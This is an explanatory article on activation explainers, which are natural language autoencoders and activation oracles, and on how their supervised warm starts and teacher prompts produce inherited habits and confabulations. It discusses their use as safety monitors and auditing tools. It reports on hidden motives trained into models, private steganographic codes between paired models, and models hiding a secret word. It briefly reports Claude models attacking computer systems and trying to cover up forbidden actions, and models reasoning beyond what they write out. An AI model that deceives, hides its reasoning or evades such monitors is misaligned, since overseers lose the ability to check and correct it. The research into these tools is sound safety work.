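# How supervised initialization shapes what activation explainers report

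## What activation explainers are and why they start from supervised examples

An activation explainer is a language model trained to take the internal state of another language model, called the target model, as input and write text about it. People build explainers because the target's internal state consists of many numbers that nobody can read directly, and because some of what the target computes never appears in its written output. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses explainers to examine new models before release and has published trained explainers for several open models.

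A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) called an embedding for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds to the vector at every token position, using the vectors at that position and earlier ones. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position.

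By the middle layers, an activation carries much more than the identity of its token. For example, suppose a history text breaks off partway through a name, at "in the Annals of the Jos". The activation at the last position has to help the model predict "eon", the rest of "Joseon". It may also carry the facts that the text is about Korea, that it reads like a formal chronicle, and that the king's men have just arrested a group of officials, or it may carry only some of these. Neither the text nor the model's next token shows which of these facts the activation carries.

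Explainers are hard to train with ordinary supervised learning, which needs each input paired with a correct answer. Any text run through the target model yields thousands of activation vectors to use as inputs, but neither a human expert nor a stronger language model can determine what a vector represents by inspecting it.

### Labelled examples and reconstruction

Researchers can get around this problem by training the explainer only on cases where they already know something that the activation should contain. They usually create these cases by putting an instruction into a conversation and recording the target model's activations. They then train the explainer to answer questions whose answers follow from the instruction. In a data set by Pan and colleagues, for instance, a user asks the assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The explainer receives an activation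 from that conversation and a question about how the assistant engages the user, and learns to answer that the assistant presents such paradoxes. Karvonen and colleagues call question-answering models of this kind activation oracles.

Labels exist only where somebody could arrange to know the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the central weakness of supervised explainers, because the training data are narrow and the explainer has to generalize to everything outside them. The paper also points out that the oracle can use the question to guess an answer. If an auditor asks whether the target model represented the user as a Russian speaker, "yes" is a plausible reply whatever the activation contains.

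Their alternative, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), takes its training signal from the activation itself. It consists of two models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a text explanation, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. Nobody has to know what the activation means to apply this criterion. Chalnev independently arrived at a closely related design.

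Another signal of this sort comes from the target model itself rather than from reconstruction by a second trained model. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) trains a model to write sample passages instead of descriptions. The reward is the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) between the vector the model is given and the activations that its passage produces in the target model. Anyone can check such a passage by running the target model on it. There is no equivalent check for an NLA's statement that the user is probably a native Russian speaker, so it is harder to know what to trust in an NLA's descriptions.

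### How an NLA works

The target model stays frozen throughout. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues run text through it and record the activation h at one layer, which is two thirds of the way through the network in the three Claude models they evaluated most fully. They rescale every h to length 1. About 95 per cent of the text resembles pretraining data, the general material a language model first learns from, and the rest comes from the later training of earlier Claude models.

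The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model. It receives a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation in four or five snippets and has a placeholder token in the middle. The training code replaces the placeholder's embedding with the activation h, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then generates its explanation token by token, up to roughly 500 tokens. Because the tokens are sampled randomly, the same activation yields a somewhat different explanation each time.

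The constant matters. For open models, the researchers make the inserted vector much longer than a typical embedding, and they suggest the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer as a workable setting. They guess, though they have not studied this closely, that a long vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers mostly unchanged and so reaches the layers whose weights can use it.

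The reconstructor is another copy of the target model, cut off after the layer that h came from. It takes the explanation, wrapped in a short prompt, as input. A learned affine map (multiplication by a matrix, plus a constant vector) then turns the vector at the last token into an estimate of h. The reconstructor has no access to the original text, so any information about h that its own weights don't supply has to come from the explanation.

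Write V for the verbalizer, R for the reconstructor and z for an explanation. The loss is the average squared distance between the true activation and the rebuilt one:

L = E‖h − R(z)‖², with z sampled from V(· | h)

Because the raw number means little on its own, the researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time gives an FVE of 0, and exact recovery gives 1. If guessing the average gave a mean squared error of 0.5 and the trained pair reduced it to 0.2, the FVE would be 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 0.6. A verbalizer that wrote the same paragraph for every activation could not get above 0, however apt the paragraph, because the reconstructor would receive the same input each time.

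Training has two stages. The first, the warm start, trains both halves on supervised examples before they get any signal from reconstruction. Since correct descriptions of activations do not exist, the researchers use text summarization as a proxy task. They cut text snippets at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have a teacher model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarize the text up to the cut without seeing the activation. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This stage alone typically brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

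Reconstruction training comes next. At each step, the researchers draw a batch of activations, sample explanations from the verbalizer, and run the explanations through the reconstructor. They then update both models on the same batch.

For the reconstructor this is plain regression: the explanations are the inputs, the original activations are the targets, and the model takes one gradient step to reduce the squared error. The verbalizer cannot learn the same way, because a string of sampled words stands between it and the loss, and gradients do not pass through a sampled word. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with the negative of the error as its reward:

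r(h, z) = −‖h − R(z)‖²

For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of explanations for the same activation, compares their rewards, and makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. Within a step, the reconstructor stays fixed while it scores the explanations, and its own update sends no gradient to the verbalizer.

They make two changes to this reward in practice. One is a logarithmic transformation, which they added to tame a few very large errors in an early experiment. It has since lost its purpose, and in informal tests the writing was clearly better without it at the same FVE, though training converged more slowly. The other is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the verbalizer's word probabilities away from those it had after the warm start. In its usual form, the quantity to maximize becomes

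E[r(h, z)] − β · KL(V(· | h) ‖ V₀(· | h))

where V₀ is the verbalizer at the end of the warm start, KL measures how far apart the two distributions are, and β sets the price. The penalty keeps the explanations readable, and it also ties them to wherever the warm start left them.

The FVE then rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the total number of steps by about the same factor. The Claude NLAs ended between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, a day and a half of reinforcement learning on sixteen H100 processors raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71, so the starting value was more than half of the final one.

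### Why the warm start exists

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first started from unmodified copies of the target model, but training was unstable. A language model is trained to take only token embeddings as input, and an activation from a much later layer is unlike those embeddings, so the untrained verbalizer produced nonsense. Reinforcement learning can only choose among the explanations that the verbalizer happens to sample, so when all of them are nonsense, there is very little signal to learn from.

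The other failure occurred in some early runs without the warm start, where the text degenerated into garble even though the FVE, the only measure in the loss, went up. Two large models that train together can develop a private code in which odd strings of tokens stand for regions of activation space, and such a code may carry more information per token than English. The researchers call this steganography. They expect that enough optimization would eventually produce it even after a warm start, though they have not seen it in their warm-started runs. When they paraphrased the explanations from those runs, shuffled the snippets or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

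The squared error doesn't require the explanation to be readable or true. Suppose the target model is processing a passage about a Korean dynasty, and the explanation names a king whom the passage never mentions. The claim is false, but it may still help the reconstructor, because activations for texts about that king presumably lie close to activations for texts about the dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report this type of mistake, called confabulation, in which an explanation makes a specific claim that the source text contradicts or does not support.

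An NLA's explanations are readable because of the warm start, and the KL penalty preserves that readability. The warm start trains the verbalizer on text that another model, the teacher, wrote without seeing any activations. The verbalizer learns from this text how to extract information from a vector, but it also picks up the teacher's writing style and what the teacher tends to mention. An inherited habit is a feature of an explanation that comes from the initialization and not from the activation. The layout is clearly one, since the teacher's summaries used short paragraphs with bolded topic headings and the explanations kept that format throughout reconstruction training.

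### What people use explainers for

A habit of layout is harmless. Habits of content are a more serious matter, because people now draw conclusions about models from these explanations.

During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. NLA explanations referred to that language well before the model began writing in it, as though it were already settled as the user's "real" language. This led the auditors to suspect a fault in the training data, and they found examples that paired a translated prompt with an answer still in the original language. These examples are strong confirmation because they can be checked without relying on the explainer.

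Other uses lack that kind of check. Anthropic reports that explanations showed signs of the model recognizing a test on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, against less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. No document could confirm the 26 per cent figure. In a staged exercise, auditors had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Those with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3 per cent for those with other interpretability tools.

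In May 2026 Anthropic considered NLAs too compute-intensive for large-scale monitoring during training, since each activation takes hundreds of tokens of output. By December the demand had grown. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes Anthropic's interpretability team shifting from seeking a full account of how networks function to research that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. A main reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what the model computes. Lindsey cites a finding in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the developer's published account of the model's tests) that the model is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

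Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The team also investigates incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on knowing what was happening inside the model when it acted, and a phrase that an explainer learned from its teacher could easily be mistaken for evidence of that.

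### Where a phrase comes from

A rhyming couplet shows how hard the sources are to separate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and took the activation at the line break after it. The model later ended the second line with "rabbit", but that word had not appeared anywhere by the line break. The explanation of the activation ended with a snippet that began "Final token 'rabbit' followed by newline" and then gave possible continuations of the verse.

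This misdescribes the text, because the line ends in "grab it". The sentence's form clearly comes from the researchers' instruction that the teacher end every summary with a comment on the last token and what it implied. That instruction doesn't explain the word "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit wording in the explanation to mouse wording, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the target model along the difference between the two. The steering worked about half the time, and the couplet then tended to end in "mouse" or "house". This is decent evidence that the explanation captured something the target model uses. It doesn't quite rule out the possibility that the activation carried only information about the carrot and the sound of "grab it", and that the verbalizer, itself a copy of a capable language model, worked out the rhyme on its own.

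The snippet also describes the line break as the set-up for a "likely humorous reveal". The teacher's instructions were to list whatever would matter for predicting the next words, so the verbalizer had learned to write forecasts whether or not a given activation contained a plan. A reader who takes the phrase as a sign that the target model plans ahead may therefore be wrong. The same explanation also quotes a line about a white jacket that is not in the prompt and has no obvious source.

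People who build or rely on an explainer need to know how much of its output comes from the activation and how much from the warm start, and whether further reconstruction training changes that balance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their teacher's summaries introduce "unknown biases". They tried to limit these by using mostly pretraining-like text in the warm start, since it has no assistant character for the teacher to make guesses about, but they say they did not study the question carefully.

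## Choosing the first training task

Summarization is one of several tasks that researchers have used to begin training an explainer. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trained a model to answer questions about activations from conversations that contain a hidden instruction. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) combined those questions with yes/no questions about a text and with the task of predicting the words near an activation. Whichever task comes first, its examples teach the explainer how to decode a vector and what kind of text to write.

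| Task | Where the activation comes from | What the explainer has to do | Target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-instruction question | A conversation in which an instruction sets the assistant's manner | Answer "What is the assistant's tone?" | "Formal and professional" |
| Yes/no classification | The end of a film review | Answer "Is this sentiment positive?" | "Yes" |
| Nearby text | A history text that breaks off at "in the Annals of the Jos" | Reproduce the words just before | "is described in detail in the Annals of the" |
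| Teacher summary | The same history text | Explain the activation in a few snippets | Five short paragraphs, one of them beginning "Formal historical chronicle style maintained" |

### What each task teaches

Pan and colleagues built 16,732 question-and-answer items. In these items, a hidden instruction gives the assistant a persona or a constraint, such as talking like a pirate, and a language model given that instruction writes the answers. The explainer receives only activations. For part of the data, Pan and colleagues withhold the activations over the instruction, so the explainer has to detect traces of it in the activations over later tokens.

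This trains an explainer to describe an assistant's manner and orders. It gives no practice with things the target model works out for itself, and none at declining to answer. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that the activations often don't contain the answers to these questions, and that the data may therefore reward guessing. Training raises the probability that the explainer assigns to the target text. If the activation tells it nothing about the answer, the best it can do is to fall back on how common each answer is for that question:

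P(answer | question, activation) = P(answer | question)

For a question about tone, a guess of "formal and professional" will be right fairly often, and a reader can't distinguish it from an answer based on the activation. The explainer can pick up stock phrases in the same way. In the item about quantum paradoxes that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reprint, the target answer ends with "sparking curiosity and deeper inquiry", which contains no information about the activation.

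PastLens trains the explainer to reproduce the tokens that precede an activation taken from ordinary text, so no one has to write questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a version with targets of 1 to 50 tokens. Any corpus supplies plenty of examples, every target is correct, and the explainer doesn't pick up a teacher's prose style. But it only learns to recover wording. At the line break in the carrot couplet, the target would be something like "had to grab it", and the loss would penalize any mention of a rabbit, even if the activation strongly encoded one.

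Karvonen and colleagues train their oracles on a mixture of about a million examples. About 400,000 are hidden-instruction questions and yes/no questions, with the yes/no questions adapted from seven existing data sets. The other 600,000 or so ask for up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. Predicting the tokens that follow doesn't necessarily reveal the target model's plans, because the target model didn't write the text. Bauer and colleagues point out that an explainer can predict the continuation of a pretraining document fairly well from the earlier text, without knowing much about what the target model was doing.

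The mixture helped. Karvonen and colleagues held the total at 400,000 examples for one open model, Qwen3-8B, and used 60 per cent of them for nearby-text prediction. Most scores still improved, so the gain came from variety as well as volume. The finished oracles could also report information that was not in the text. One test used models that had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, PersonaQA, the researchers fine-tuned a model on invented biographies and then gave it only a person's name. Accuracy on questions such as the person's favourite food rose from about 5 per cent for an untrained open model to about 14 per cent with the full mixture. That accuracy is low, but the oracle could not have reached it by recovering the input text, which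 contained only the name.

Chalnev's cycle-consistent oracles, from March 2026, began with similar training and then learned to reconstruct activations. Chalnev first trained the explainer on about 50,000 examples, a mix of LatentQA questions and prediction of surrounding tokens, and then ran 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning on activations from Qwen3-8B. The resulting descriptions were mostly guesses about the context. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. For sums with two-digit answers, only 52 per cent of descriptions contained the right first digit, and the explainer mostly repeated a few numbers such as 5, 10, 12 and 15. The activations did contain the first digit, since a linear probe (a simple classifier trained directly on them) recovered it every time. The descriptions were also almost useless for identifying a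 text's language, scoring 51 per cent on a yes/no test. The score rose to 79 per cent after Chalnev added multilingual text to the training data.

Chalnev suspects that reconstruction training reinforces whatever kind of text the explainer starts out writing, because the reconstructor learns to work from that kind of text. The explainer would then get better at whichever task it started with, whether guessing the original passage or writing a description. This is plausible, but Chalnev had not yet tested it by comparing different starting tasks.

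Teacher summaries give the explainer practice at describing a text's topic, genre and likely continuation without a question to guide it. But the teacher sees only the text. If the target model has misinterpreted the passage, or has already computed an answer that the text doesn't state, the summary can mention this only by chance. The features the teacher lists also depend heavily on its instructions.

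### A first task that later training failed to override

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared two of these starting points. They took four training checkpoints of the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6, including one from the end of the warm start, and trained each further on the LatentQA questions to turn it into an activation oracle. They did the same with PastLens models trained on between 16,000 and 3 million sequences, and with a plain copy of Opus 4.6. They then tested all the resulting oracles on versions of the NLA evaluations posed as questions.

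Every NLA checkpoint beat the plain copy, but more reconstruction training did not reliably help, and the warm-start checkpoint sometimes beat later ones. The PastLens models were often competitive with the NLA checkpoints, and training them was simpler and took less compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that an NLA is not currently the most practical starting point for an oracle.

These results suggest that much of the benefit comes from practice at turning activations into text of almost any kind. They are weaker evidence that reconstruction training adds nothing, because all the models went through the same small question set afterwards. If that set rewards vague answers, as Bauer and colleagues believe, it may have hidden differences between the starting points.

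The longest PastLens runs used two and three million sequences. On an evaluation called CoT Hints (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer), the resulting models tried to reproduce the preceding tokens instead of answering the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the question training failed to override the PastLens habit. That is plausible because, if the second stage used each of Pan and colleagues' items once, three million sequences outnumber them by about 180 to 1.

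They report this failure only for CoT Hints. A builder who had checked only the other evaluations would have concluded that the oracle answered questions properly, even though it could still revert to its old task on a certain type of input. Anyone who starts with a large token-prediction stage should therefore test whether the answers change with the question on each kind of input the oracle will meet.

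An early task doesn't always have a lasting effect. When Bauer and colleagues trained an oracle on one task after another, it forgot the tasks that were missing from the current stage, and they now recommend drawing at least 10 per cent of the data at every stage from other tasks. The two findings are compatible because a long first stage followed by a short second one differs from a series of more even stages. Neither group reports how much question training it would take to override the effect of a PastLens stage of three million sequences.

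### Released oracles on safety questions

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes how the Qwen3 versions of the oracles released by Karvonen and colleagues performed on questions that a safety researcher might ask. The answers were often vague. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), which summarizes these tests, reports that about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. When the researchers pushed for specifics, the oracles confidently made them up. For example, for a problem about circular arrangements of plates, one oracle talked about arranging the letters in BANANA.

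Many apparent successes turned out to be text inversion, in which the oracle answers by recovering the words near an activation and reports nothing further that the model computed. Most of the training mixture rewards this. For example, if the text just before an activation mentions modular arithmetic, the oracle might answer that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic. That answer may be correct even if the oracle detected no uncertainty.

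The researchers therefore built three tasks in which the nearby words don't reveal the answer, and the oracles scored at or near chance on all of them. In the first, an oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target model had written any of it, and it produced the same few numbers regardless of the problem. In the second, the target model had changed its answer to match the user's stated preference and then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle could not reliably distinguish this reasoning from reasoning that the user had not influenced.

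The third task used problems with a key fact missing. The researchers collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that the target model had written both when it had all the facts and when it didn't, so the tokens were identical and only the earlier context differed. The oracle gave the same verdict in both conditions for 53 of the 54 phrases. The oracle may not be the only cause of this poor result, because the target model often fails to detect that anything is missing, and some of those activations may hold no trace of the gap.

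Oracles did better at explaining why a reasoning model was about to change course. When the researchers edited the earlier reasoning to change the cause but kept the words at the activation the same, the correct answers mostly repeated nearby keywords, which again points to text inversion. The oracles did succeed in detecting a vector that the researchers had added to the target model's activations, even before its effect showed in the model's writing. They could also often pick the right reason for a change of course from a list of plausible ones.

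An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge instead of the activation. It is a capable language model, and on topics that Chinese models censor, its answers came mostly from what it had learned in pretraining. Running the oracle on the same question with no activation exposes this, and the researchers want this check to become standard.

Bauer and colleagues dispute part of this picture. They found that Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" to yes/no questions whatever the content, which lowers accuracy to chance even when the oracle has detected a signal. On detecting answers altered to please the user, the original oracle scored 0.50 on accuracy but 0.83 on AUC, the probability that it rates a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). Correcting for this bias matters when scoring such tools, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because AUC was also no higher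 than 0.60 in the safety tests, which used 20 prompts and a larger Qwen model.

The default "No" is itself an inherited habit. A user who puts one yes/no question to one activation has no way of seeing it.

### Repairing the questions

Bauer and colleagues then tried to write a better first task, with questions that the oracle could plausibly answer from the activations but not from the nearby text. The workshop abstract of *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls these two properties solvability and targetedness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read reasoning that the target model had written, split it in two, and wrote a question about the second part for the oracle to answer from activations over the first. Data generated by the target model is called on-policy.

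They scored the results on AObench, a set of eleven evaluations they built, where guessing earns an overall score of 0. Replacing LatentQA with the new questions, and changing nothing else, raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Using the target model's own output instead of pretraining text for token prediction raised it from 0.244 to 0.274. The complete recipe, which also fed activations from five adjacent layers to the oracle and doubled the strength of the injected vectors, scored 0.435.

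The oracle became less vague. Its specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205, though much of its text was still generic. It invented more at first, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to the new questions, because these trained it to make definite claims that a judge could mark as false. With the later changes, the score for avoiding invention rose from 68.8 to 84.6 per cent. A builder who tracks only the rate of false claims could easily reject the better data at that first step, because vague answers are rarely false.

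Bauer and colleagues consider the gains in capability marginal and the gains in usability substantial. Language models graded the open-ended answers, and those grades are noisy. The project's full paper reports a clear improvement from the extra layers, while its workshop abstract reports no substantial benefit from them. The evidence for swapping the questions is stronger, because the swap gave the largest single gain and the researchers repeated it with three random seeds.

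Bauer and colleagues found that changing what the oracle first learned to answer was more effective than correcting its faults after supervised training. They tried preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but this often left the oracle producing only a narrow range of outputs. Reinforcement learning against a rubric improved some evaluations and damaged others. They blame the judge, which could not reliably distinguish good oracle answers from bad ones.

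Checking whether repeated answers agree is a partial remedy that requires no training. On the secret-word task, the oracle was right 46.6 per cent of the time when it gave a single answer. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed, and accuracy rose to 94.3 per cent on the 19.4 per cent of cases that were left. This filters out random invention, but not a habit that all ten samples share. If an oracle offers the same few numbers for every sum, its samples might still agree closely.

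The source of the training activations matters too. Bauer and colleagues suggest training oracles on activations from fine-tuned models to make them better at spotting what fine-tuning changed. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports a risk. It compares oracles trained with the same questions and procedure on activations from either plain Qwen3-8B or a version trained to hide a secret word. Oracles trained on a secret-keeping model can acquire a blind spot for that model's word, probably because the word was present in the activations throughout training but none of the target answers depended on it, so the oracle learned to disregard it.

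### What a question contributes to its answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks. It replied that users choose the string "C4YOURSELF" to be "sticky" in their minds, a theory about memorable brand names that had nothing to do with the conversation. They find errors like this harder to deal with in an oracle than in an NLA. A "why" question implies that there is a reason and indicates what form the answer should take, so a fluent language model can supply one with no help from the activation. The NLA's fixed prompt contains no such hint, so if an NLA explanation brings up a subject that nobody mentioned, the subject can't have come from the prompt, though it may have come from the warm start.

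Wording matters for the same reason. In the tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, simple rephrasings raised or lowered scores by 10 per cent. One pair was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question includes a hypothesis. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of their secret-keeping tests, chose the better one using separate validation prompts, and reported its results. That is a fair way to measure what an oracle can do, but an auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model has no validation prompts to choose with.

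Questions still have advantages. An NLA explanation has room for only a few snippets, which may not include the property an auditor cares about. A probe can test for that property, but somebody has to collect examples and train a new probe for each property. Anthropic describes activation oracles as probes "on demand", since the researcher only has to write the property down. In the secret-word test, the oracle received activations from the start of the assistant's turn and the question "What is the secret word?", while competing methods needed custom tools and tuning.

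An auditor can also easily hold the question constant. If they ask about user influence in the same words for a hundred activations, the wording can't explain why the oracle is more likely to answer "Yes" for some of them. This is why AUC recovered a signal that accuracy had missed. Anyone using an oracle in an audit should compare its answers across activations, including some where the correct answer is known, before relying on any single answer.

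Comparison doesn't remove every problem. An oracle answers only the questions people ask it, and it would have been odd to ask in advance about the users' supposed native languages in the Opus 4.6 audit. Anthropic also raises the case of a target model that represents several facts about a user but has not inferred from them that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess demographics may make that inference itself and report it as the target model's belief. It would do so more often for Irish users than for others, so its answers would vary with the activation just as correct answers would.

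## Choosing the teacher model and its prompt

Users don't ask an NLA questions, but its builders ask the teacher model the same question about several hundred thousand training texts, and the verbalizer learns to write like the answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the full prompt they gave to Claude Opus 4.5, so readers can trace some patterns in the trained verbalizer's explanations to single instructions.

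Claude has to name the four or five most important features a language model would use to predict what comes after a snippet of text, focusing on what the model "must be 'thinking about'" where the text stops. Claude should order the features by their importance for predicting the next tokens and describe each in roughly 5 to 15 words, and it may quote the text. The last item must describe the very end of the text. The prompt lists ten types of feature as inspiration, most with an invented example.

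### From instructions to habits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt "leads the witness". They asked Claude to imagine the internal processing of a hypothetical model, rather than write a plain summary, because they wanted the training examples to resemble the explanations that the verbalizer would later have to write. But Claude couldn't see inside any model, so it could only describe the text in different terms. Zhang and Turner (2026), who retrained an NLA with the released code in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, also remark that Claude's guesses are in practice descriptions of the text.

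The "thinking about" wording does affect how those descriptions sound. When a passage stops in the middle of a name, an ordinary summary would say that the name is incomplete. Claude wrote that the fragment "creates immediate syntactic requirement", which sounds like a report of a constraint acting on the model. Reconstruction training provides little incentive to correct this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the reconstructor only needs text that identifies the activation, and that a sentence can do this while misdescribing what the activation does. Both descriptions of the unfinished name identify it equally well, so readers shouldn't treat words like "requires" and "expects" in an explanation as findings about how the target model works.

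The focus on prediction also makes Claude unlikely to include a fact in a list of five features if it doesn't help predict the next few words, even if it is the main point of the passage. *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder*, published on Hugging Face by AlexWortega, describes a small NLA trained with a shorter prompt of the same kind and tried on 20 politically sensitive sentences about China. One sentence stops after "On June 4, 1989, in Tiananmen Square, the Chinese government". The first point in the explanation is that the word "government" suggests a governmental action or policy, with "government implemented reforms" as an example. For a sentence about the Dalai Lama's exile, the first point is that a noun phrase should follow "for".

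An auditor could not learn from these openings whether Qwen recognizes the massacre. Their blandness may reflect Qwen's own predictions. It may also come from the teacher, DeepSeek V3, another Chinese model that might avoid the same subjects, or from a prompt that favours grammar.

The ten suggested types are all properties of a text, such as its syntax, register, genre and line of argument. None concerns the assistant's goals or who the user is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tell Claude that the list isn't a rigid checklist, but its wording still shows up in Claude's summaries. Their example of a stylistic feature begins "formal academic tone maintained throughout using passive voice", and Claude's summary of the Joseon history text has "Formal historical chronicle style maintained through passive constructions".

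In AlexWortega's NLA, names from the list, such as "Immediate semantic expectations" and "Domain/genre signals", appear as headings in the explanations. The verbalizer never sees the teacher's prompt, so it almost certainly inherited these headings from the teacher's summaries. But the list doesn't completely limit the content, since the Opus 4.6 explanations that identified a user's supposed native language went well beyond it.

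Inviting the teacher to quote probably causes more trouble. Claude can quote accurately because it has the text, but the verbalizer learns to use quotation marks without having the text. For the carrot couplet, the explanations quoted "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which was nowhere in the prompt, and the line about a white jacket seems to be another example. Readers usually assume that quoted words were copied, but quotation marks in an NLA explanation are only part of the format.

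Hedging has a similar origin. Claude may use words such as "often" and "typically" when the model "faces uncertainty", but Claude has to guess when that is. A "likely" in an explanation is therefore weak evidence about the target model's probabilities. Claude also writes a fixed four or five items, however little information the last position may contain, and the verbalizer learns to write the same number.

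The instruction about the last item matters most for reconstruction. Zhang and Turner cite earlier work on three-paragraph explanations, in which deleting the final paragraph ruined the reconstruction and deleting the other two barely affected it. They also trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of each of Claude's summaries, and it reached an FVE of 0.67, against 0.70 for the normal version. A good FVE may therefore depend mostly on the item about the final token, and it is much weaker evidence about the paragraphs on theme and context, which an auditor is more likely to care about.

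### The Joseon passage

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues print the end of one training text with Claude's summary of it. In the passage, officials of the Sarim faction are nearly executed, and the war minister, Yi Jang-gon, pleads for the king's ministers to be consulted first. The text breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", partway through an account of the next day's cabinet meeting. Claude had also read an earlier part of the text, which they don't reprint.

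The table below sorts the main statements in the summary. Its last column is a judgement based on how language models work, since nobody has measured what this activation contains.

| Claude's statement | How Claude could know it | Whether the activation at "Jos" holds it |
|---|---|---|
| "Jos" must become "Joseon" | From the text and general knowledge | Almost certainly, because the next token depends on it |
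| The style is that of a formal chronicle | From the text | Probably |
| The story is moving on to a cabinet meeting the following day | From the text | Plausibly, at least in outline |
| The arrests took place on November 15, 1519 | From the earlier part | Perhaps the period, but the exact day is doubtful |
| The title of the Annals has appeared twice before | By looking back and counting | Perhaps that the title is familiar, but the count is doubtful |
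| An earlier heading reads "Jo will become the King" | From the earlier part | The exact words are doubtful |
| The account of the meeting will include quoted speech | By guessing from the pattern so far | Only if the target model expects this too |

The doubtful entries are doubtful because of how a language model uses its context. At each position, the model can attend to the vectors for all earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to store the whole passage in the latest one. If the date becomes relevant ten words later, the model can retrieve it then. The activation at "Jos" needs to contain what helps at that position, though it also contains whatever else the earlier layers carried over.

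Claude used both the first and last of its five items to say that the dynasty's name needs completing, because it had to start with the most important feature for prediction and end with the final token. The summary never mentions Yi Jang-gon, whose plea kept the officials alive. A verbalizer trained on such summaries gets little practice at reporting facts of that kind, so their absence from an explanation is poor evidence that the activation lacks them.

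Every item also exceeds the 15-word limit Claude was given, so the prompt alone doesn't determine the training data. Another teacher might have followed the limit and left out the date and the quotations.

### When the teacher knows more than the vector holds

Suppose the target model is reading an announcement from an American university, and its activation contains the fact that this is an American university but not which one. The teacher has read the name and writes it down. During the warm start, the verbalizer has to make the teacher's summary as probable as possible given the activation alone. Write x for the text, T(s | x) for the probability that the teacher writes summary s after reading it, and P(x | h) for the probability that x is the text behind activation h. The best the verbalizer can do is

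V(s | h) = Σₓ P(x | h) · T(s | x)

After the warm start, a perfectly trained verbalizer samples from a mixture of the summaries that the teacher would write for all the texts that fit the activation. If one in fifty of those texts is about Cornell, the verbalizer will name Cornell one time in fifty and some other university most of the rest of the time. It will seldom write "an American university", because the teacher had the name in its input and was instructed to "be specific and precise". The warm start therefore trains the verbalizer to invent details in this way.

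*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives an example in which the source text announces an event run by a Korean language programme and mentions Cornell gift cards. The NLA's explanation correctly describes an event promoting Korean at an American university, but places it at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA had also been through 500 rounds of reconstruction training, so the warm start may not be the only cause of the error.

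An error of this kind can contain correct information. For a text about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA wrongly reported a reference to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" (the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty). The activation may well have encoded the correct type of source, which the verbalizer then turned into a specific title.

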